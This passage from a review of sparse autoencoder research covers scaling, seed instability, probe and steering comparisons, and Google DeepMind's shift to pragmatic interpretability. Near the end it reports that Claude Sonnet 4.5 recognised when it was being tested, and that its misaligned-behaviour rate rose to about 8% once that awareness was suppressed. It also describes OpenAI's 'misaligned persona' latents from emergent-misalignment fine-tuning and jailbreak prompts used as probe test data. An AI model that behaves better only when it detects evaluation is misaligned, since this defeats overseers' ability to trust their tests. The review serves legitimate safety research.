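Splitting could also limit what larger SAEs discover. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) treats training as a choice of how to allocate latents. Suppose the *i*-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to *i* to the power −(1 + α), and the loss on a curve covered by *n* latents is proportional to *n* to the power −β. If β is smaller than α, refining a common curve eventually reduces the loss more than learning a rare feature does. In one simulation with a single curve, an SAE with 100 million latents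 found only 3 million features.

Nobody knows α or β for a real model, and Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. There is some reason to hope they don't. When the points in their toy data varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, extra latents soon stopped helping. The circles in GPT-2 have this kind of variation, and Engels and colleagues thought they were better described as cones. The pile-up is therefore only a possibility, but a worrying one for anyone who hopes to find the features still missing from SAEs of Claude 3 Sonnet by training ever larger SAEs.

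### Taking latents apart

Even where features are single directions, an SAE's latents may not match them. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) tested whether the latents form a complete set and whether they are atomic, with no smaller parts.

To test completeness, they moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. An improved reconstruction meant that the latent carried information the smaller SAE lacked, while a worse one meant that it duplicated information already there. Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE tended to improve reconstruction. An SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 of these when compared with an SAE half its size, including one for the phrase "make sure". This shows that the smaller SAEs are incomplete, and they found new latents at each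 increase in size they tried, up to 12,288 latents.

Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one, which suggested that they were combinations of those latents. For example, if a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, so that two fire for a blue square. A larger SAE can reduce its sparsity penalty by learning nine latents, one for each combination, so that only one fires.

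Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The second SAE represented each direction as a sum of about four parts, drawn from a set of 2,304. The parts of a latent for Albert Einstein, for example, included ones for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words beginning with E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

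This is good evidence that many latents have meaningful internal structure, but weaker evidence about what the model's own units are. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The second SAE has its own sparsity constraint, so its parts need not be atomic either. The word experiment by Prieto and colleagues suggests another reason for Einstein's direction to overlap with Germany's, which is that the two often appear together. Leask and colleagues don't claim to have found the right units, and are unsure whether any exist. They recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and using whichever suits the task.

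### Changing only the random seed

If latents were the model's own units, two SAEs trained on the same data should find the same ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting values. They counted a latent as recurring in another run if that run had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%.

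The unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones and tended to respond to superficial patterns such as word fragments. Removing them did little damage to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. The unstable share fell with more training but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

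The directions these latents spanned together were similar from run to run, so the latents were not pure noise. An experiment on synthetic data shows how this can happen. When 20 of 100 features shared a two-dimensional plane, the SAEs found the plane, but each run divided it differently. Individual latents in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, while those for the other 80 features recurred almost always. But in GPT-2 the shared region was large, with an effective dimension around 60% of the layer's, so the match between runs is much weaker evidence of where any particular feature lies.

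Stability reflects something about the model, since the share of stable latents fell sharply on a GPT-2 with random weights, although automated descriptions of the latents could still score well. But a stable latent can be wrong, because absorption follows from the training objective and every run may make the same mistake. SAEs with the older ReLU design were much more stable than TopK ones, with 81% of latents recurring in nearly every run, yet they explained less of the variance (83% against 89%). TopK SAEs also recovered the most known features in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments. High agreement between runs is therefore not a reason to think one type of SAE is closer to the truth.

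### What SAEs leave out

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the part of the activations that SAEs fail to reconstruct in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A large enough SAE should eventually capture this error if it consists only of features that smaller SAEs have not learned. A linear function of the original activation predicted 70–95% of the variance in the size of the error and 15–72% of the variance in the error itself. Larger SAEs mostly did poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

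The linearly predictable part of the error shrank as the SAEs grew, as expected if it contains features that don't yet have a latent. The rest stayed about the same size in the middle layers examined, as long as the number of active latents was fixed. SAEs trained on this remainder produced less interpretable latents, but leaving it out still worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. If the trend continues beyond the sizes tested, SAEs will still miss some of this remainder however many latents they have.

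### The missing count

None of these measurements shows that a language model represents more features than it has dimensions. Under the definition Shi and colleagues adopt, features are in superposition only if their directions overlap and a single decoder can recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Overlap between latents satisfies at most the first condition.

Prieto and colleagues could count the features in an 800-dimensional version of their word network because they knew what the features were. With a recovery threshold of 0.5, they found 522 words that a linear decoder could read and another 4,073 that needed a nonlinear one, or nearly six words per dimension. With linear decoders alone, they would have counted fewer features than dimensions. The type of decoder also matters in theory. Doubling the number of features that can be active at once nearly quadruples the width a layer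 needs for a linear decoder to read every combination, but at most roughly doubles the width needed for the best sparse methods.

For a language model, one would also have to decide what counts as a feature. Haiku's representation of the character count is 150 features in six dimensions if each count is a feature, or one feature if the whole curve is. Treating each count as a feature would still leave the question of how accurately it can be read, because the probes that Gurnee and colleagues trained to identify the exact count were typically off by five characters.

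## Trials on practical tasks and Google DeepMind's change of priorities

An SAE might be useful even if its latents are not the features the model itself uses. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team published the results of a project that tested this. The team had put a lot of work into SAEs but was unsure how well they worked, because there was no list of true features to compare against. They thought current SAEs were far from capturing a model's true concepts, and they were not sure that such concepts exist. An approximate picture of a model's internals might still be enough to show, for example, that the model is only pretending to share its developers' aims. But the team reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with problems that hard, they should already help with some task that matters for reasons unrelated to interpretability.

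### Detecting harmful intent

The team tried to detect whether a user is asking for something harmful from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a Google chat model. The standard tool, a linear probe, can use every direction in the activations, so it may pick up accidental patterns in its training data. The team expected a probe limited to a few SAE latents to be less prone to this, and therefore to do better in out-of-distribution tests, which use a different kind of data from the training data.

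The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them out of distribution on 3,850 prompts from other datasets. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are text added to get around a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts quoted harmful-looking text but asked only for something like a word count. The jailbreaks and harmless requests in the test did not appear in the training data.

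The team measured performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. Ordinary linear probes scored about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution test. Single latents did much worse and could not fit even the training data. Probes that used around 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse than linear probes out of distribution, where the team had predicted they would do better.

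One possible reason was that the SAEs had originally been trained on ordinary text and not on the model's conversations. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probes. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data made no clear further difference.

The team also trained ordinary linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. On new prompts from the training distribution, these probes scored only about 0.002 lower than probes trained on the original activations. On out-of-distribution prompts, they scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower with the fine-tuned SAEs. The reconstructions had evidently lost information that mattered more out of distribution.

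SAEs did help the team find flaws in their data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the team found that only the harmless set contained questions. They were not sure they would have noticed this without the SAEs. They cleaned up such differences before the final comparison, which presumably helped the linear probes too, so the final scores understate what the SAEs contributed.

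### More than a hundred other datasets

Harmful intent is a single concept, and perhaps an unusually fuzzy one. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. The two studies are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, worked on both.

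The researchers imagined a practitioner who tries several ordinary methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data. They added SAE probes to the options and checked whether test scores improved. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement when training data was scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other. In direct comparisons, they were no better than linear probes when some training labels were wrong, and they were often worse across eight out-of-distribution tests.

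One of those tests was to detect the phrase "living room". One latent seemed right for the task because its automatic description was "mentions of living rooms". It scored 0.99 on English sentences but failed on their French translations, scoring only 0.64, because it did not fire on the French phrase at all.

An earlier Anthropic study had found that SAE probes did slightly better on a task about the misuse of biology. Its SAE probes used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, while most linear probes read only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on a subset of their datasets. SAE probes beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token, and on 19.6% when only the SAE probes could use the whole prompt. The figure fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could use the whole prompt too, which means that much of the apparent advantage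 had come from giving only the SAE probes the whole prompt.

SAEs also helped to find flaws in data, but a linear probe could have revealed them too. One latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text led the researchers to suspect errors in CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was more accurate than a linear probe trained on the faulty labels. But the researchers later found that they could also have spotted the problem by looking at the sentences where the probe disagreed with the labels. SAEs still have the practical advantage of separating several patterns at once, often with descriptions already available.

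### Steering with latents

Researchers also use SAEs for steering, which means changing a model's activations to influence what it writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making two Gemma 2 models work a given concept into their answers. A language model gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them made it zero.

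The researchers took 500 concepts for each layer tested from descriptions of SAE latents. Every concept therefore had a latent that was supposed to match it, which should have favoured the SAEs. They also tested how well each method could detect the concepts. These are the average scores:

| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 (asking a model to judge) |
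| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | – |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | – | 0.914 |

Difference in means is about the simplest method that uses activations. It takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. The resulting direction did better than SAE latents on both tasks.

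Choosing latents with labelled examples raised the SAEs' detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, which suggests that many latents had poor descriptions and that better latents for the concepts were available. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs' low scores partly reflect the automatic descriptions. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, almost as high as the improved SAEs, and choosing latents this way did not improve steering. Linear probes were among the best detectors but were worse than SAEs at steering, so a direction that detects a concept may be a poor way to control it.

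More than a year later, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied in *Steering LLMs?* that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. They replaced the automatic descriptions with the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They measured how often each latent fired in posts with a given tag, then kept the 50 best matches that passed further filters. They also chose the steering strength separately for each latent. On several sites, the SAE's average score was close to LoRA's in *AxBench*, but still below prompting.

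This shows that some latents steer well, but the comparison with LoRA favors the SAE. LoRA was scored on the original concepts, while the SAE was scored on concepts chosen because a latent matched them. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, which suggests they were easier, and LoRA might have improved on them too. In practice, the concept someone needs to steer may not be among the best 50 matches. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call steering with latents "controlled damage" to the model and see its value mainly in research, where it can confirm what a latent does.

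The apparent interpretability of an SAE's latents only weakly predicts how well they steer a model. For *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three models and ranked them by interpretability and by steering performance. The correlation between the rankings (Kendall's τ) was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means that the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers then chose latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's next-token predictions. This improved steering scores by about 53% on average over the best previous method, and the correlation with interpretability disappeared. Templeton and colleagues had worried in 2024 that the training loss was only a proxy for interpretability, and interpretability scores now appear to be a weak proxy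 for usefulness, at least in steering.

### What the team decided

Smith and colleagues announced in March 2025 that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", that is, research to understand and improve SAEs. They would still use SAEs as one tool among others. They planned to shift to comparing related models, studying models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering.

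The team found its own results disheartening but said they would not have justified the change on their own. It also cited work by Kantamneni and colleagues, *AxBench*, a study that found SAEs worse than other methods at removing dangerous knowledge from a model, and known faults such as absorption. The few clear successes seemed to involve niche or contrived tasks, and the team argued that good uses should not be so hard to find if SAEs were a big step forward. It speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs, but still saw value in studying their basic limitations and could imagine returning to SAEs.

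### Would a perfect SAE have done better?

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the harmful-intent experiment did not really test SAEs. Marks thought that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts that people can understand, with nothing missing, a probe on a few of its latents might generalise no better than an ordinary linear probe. On this view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which might be false however good the SAE is. Marks also considered a linear probe used only as a classifier to be an ordinary machine-learning method, so its success would be evidence that interpretability in general is less needed, not evidence against SAEs in particular.

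Nanda replied that the team had based its decision on many results and disagreed about how much weight this one deserved. Nanda thought SAEs should be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. Nanda would have accepted a slightly lower score, but thought a large gap suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a real concept in the model or because the SAEs were poor.

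Smith and colleagues had already raised similar doubts in the original post, writing that they had become much less sure that even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe out of distribution. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect set of latents would not help. The SAEs might have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. They might also represent accidental patterns just as well as real ones, so a probe with few latents would be no more likely to use the real ones. The team guessed that several of these explanations were true. Another commenter suggested that the model's concept of harmful intent might be close to the one in the datasets but not identical. An SAE that found the model's concept would do worse on the test while revealing more about the model.

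Marks's objection is convincing for the probes that used a few latents, but it does not apply to the probes on reconstructions. Those probes could use every direction, and a perfect SAE would have given them the same activations as the original model. The SAEs therefore caused the loss of 0.048 out of distribution, but this result does not show how much of the larger gap for single latents they caused.

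Marks proposed a fairer test, in which people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a classifier may rely on. In earlier work, Marks and others had done this without any examples labelled by gender, to stop a classifier from using gender when it guessed people's jobs from their biographies. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, and Marks accepted that this weakened the evidence. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar on three of their out-of-distribution tasks, with a language model judging which latents were relevant. Removing the others raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. These gains were much smaller than the drops they were meant to repair, and the method did not help on the third task.

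By the end of the exchange, the two sides held similar views. One of the post's co-authors described SAEs as a neat way to partly understand activations, more like a clustering algorithm than a way to find the model's true directions. Marks largely agreed, and said that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model's internals probably did have to change their minds.

### Pragmatic interpretability

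In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team extended this reasoning to its whole research programme. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it gave up the aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It planned instead to pick problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, find a measurable task to stand in for each one, and try the simplest methods first.

The document uses SAEs as a case study in what had gone wrong. The team had spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress mainly by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations at a given level of sparsity. It never knew how to interpret improvements, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. The team now thinks it would have learned faster from practical tasks. It concluded that SAEs are powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but that researchers who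 already know what they want to study are better off building a dataset for it.

The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to zero, but the model had also become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it. Google DeepMind also mentions a counterexample, in which SAEs seemed better than other methods at detecting personal information, except when all the text was in English.

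Some researchers still defend ambitious mechanistic interpretability (AMI), which aims to understand models fully. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published the same week, argues that full understanding makes it much easier to work out what is really going on in a model, and that "reports of AMI's death have been greatly exaggerated". The progress it cites is in finding simple circuits that faithfully describe a network's computation, so it is not mainly a defence of SAEs.

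### Later releases and present uses

Later that month, DeepMind released its largest set of SAEs so far. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes SAEs for every layer of ten Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. The release also includes transcoders, which are related to SAEs but predict a component's output from its input, helping researchers trace computations. The team fine-tuned a version of each SAE for the chat models and used a form of the Matryoshka loss to reduce absorption. The announcement repeats that fundamental SAE research is a low priority. The team released the tools because other people were using SAEs. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) cites a surge of recent work that used them to study how models carry out complex behaviour. Google DeepMind (2025) hoped that researchers would use the new tools to debug unexpected behaviour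 and audit AI agents.

OpenAI has used SAEs for this kind of discovery in its research on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad advice in a narrow area starts to misbehave more widely. Its researchers trained an SAE with 2 million latents on GPT-4o and looked for the latents whose activity had risen most after the fine-tuning. They reported that one represented a "misaligned persona" and that changing such latents changed the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes the reverse search, for latents whose activity had fallen. Several were related to the persona of a helpful assistant and had a causal link to good behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing were still developing the approach in December 2025, in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*.

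The researchers did not have to name the persona in advance or collect examples of it, as a linear probe would have required. They needed only a short list of candidate latents, which they could test by changing each one, so the latents did not have to be the model's true units.

SAEs can also help people explore large collections of text. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used them to search the training data of Tulu 3, an open model. The search revealed that maths prompts with a particular format led the model to write "I hope it is correct".

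Anthropic continues to work on SAEs while developing alternatives. Its June 2026 *Circuits Updates* called SAEs a valuable tool and introduced a version that averages over whole turns of a conversation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, published in May 2026, presented a method that turns activations into written descriptions. The paper says researchers have learned a great deal from SAEs, but that SAE output is complex and not self-explanatory.

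A fluent description can still be wrong, so the new method also needs a test where the answer is known. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports such a test, in which AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents given the descriptions did better than those with the baseline tools, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.
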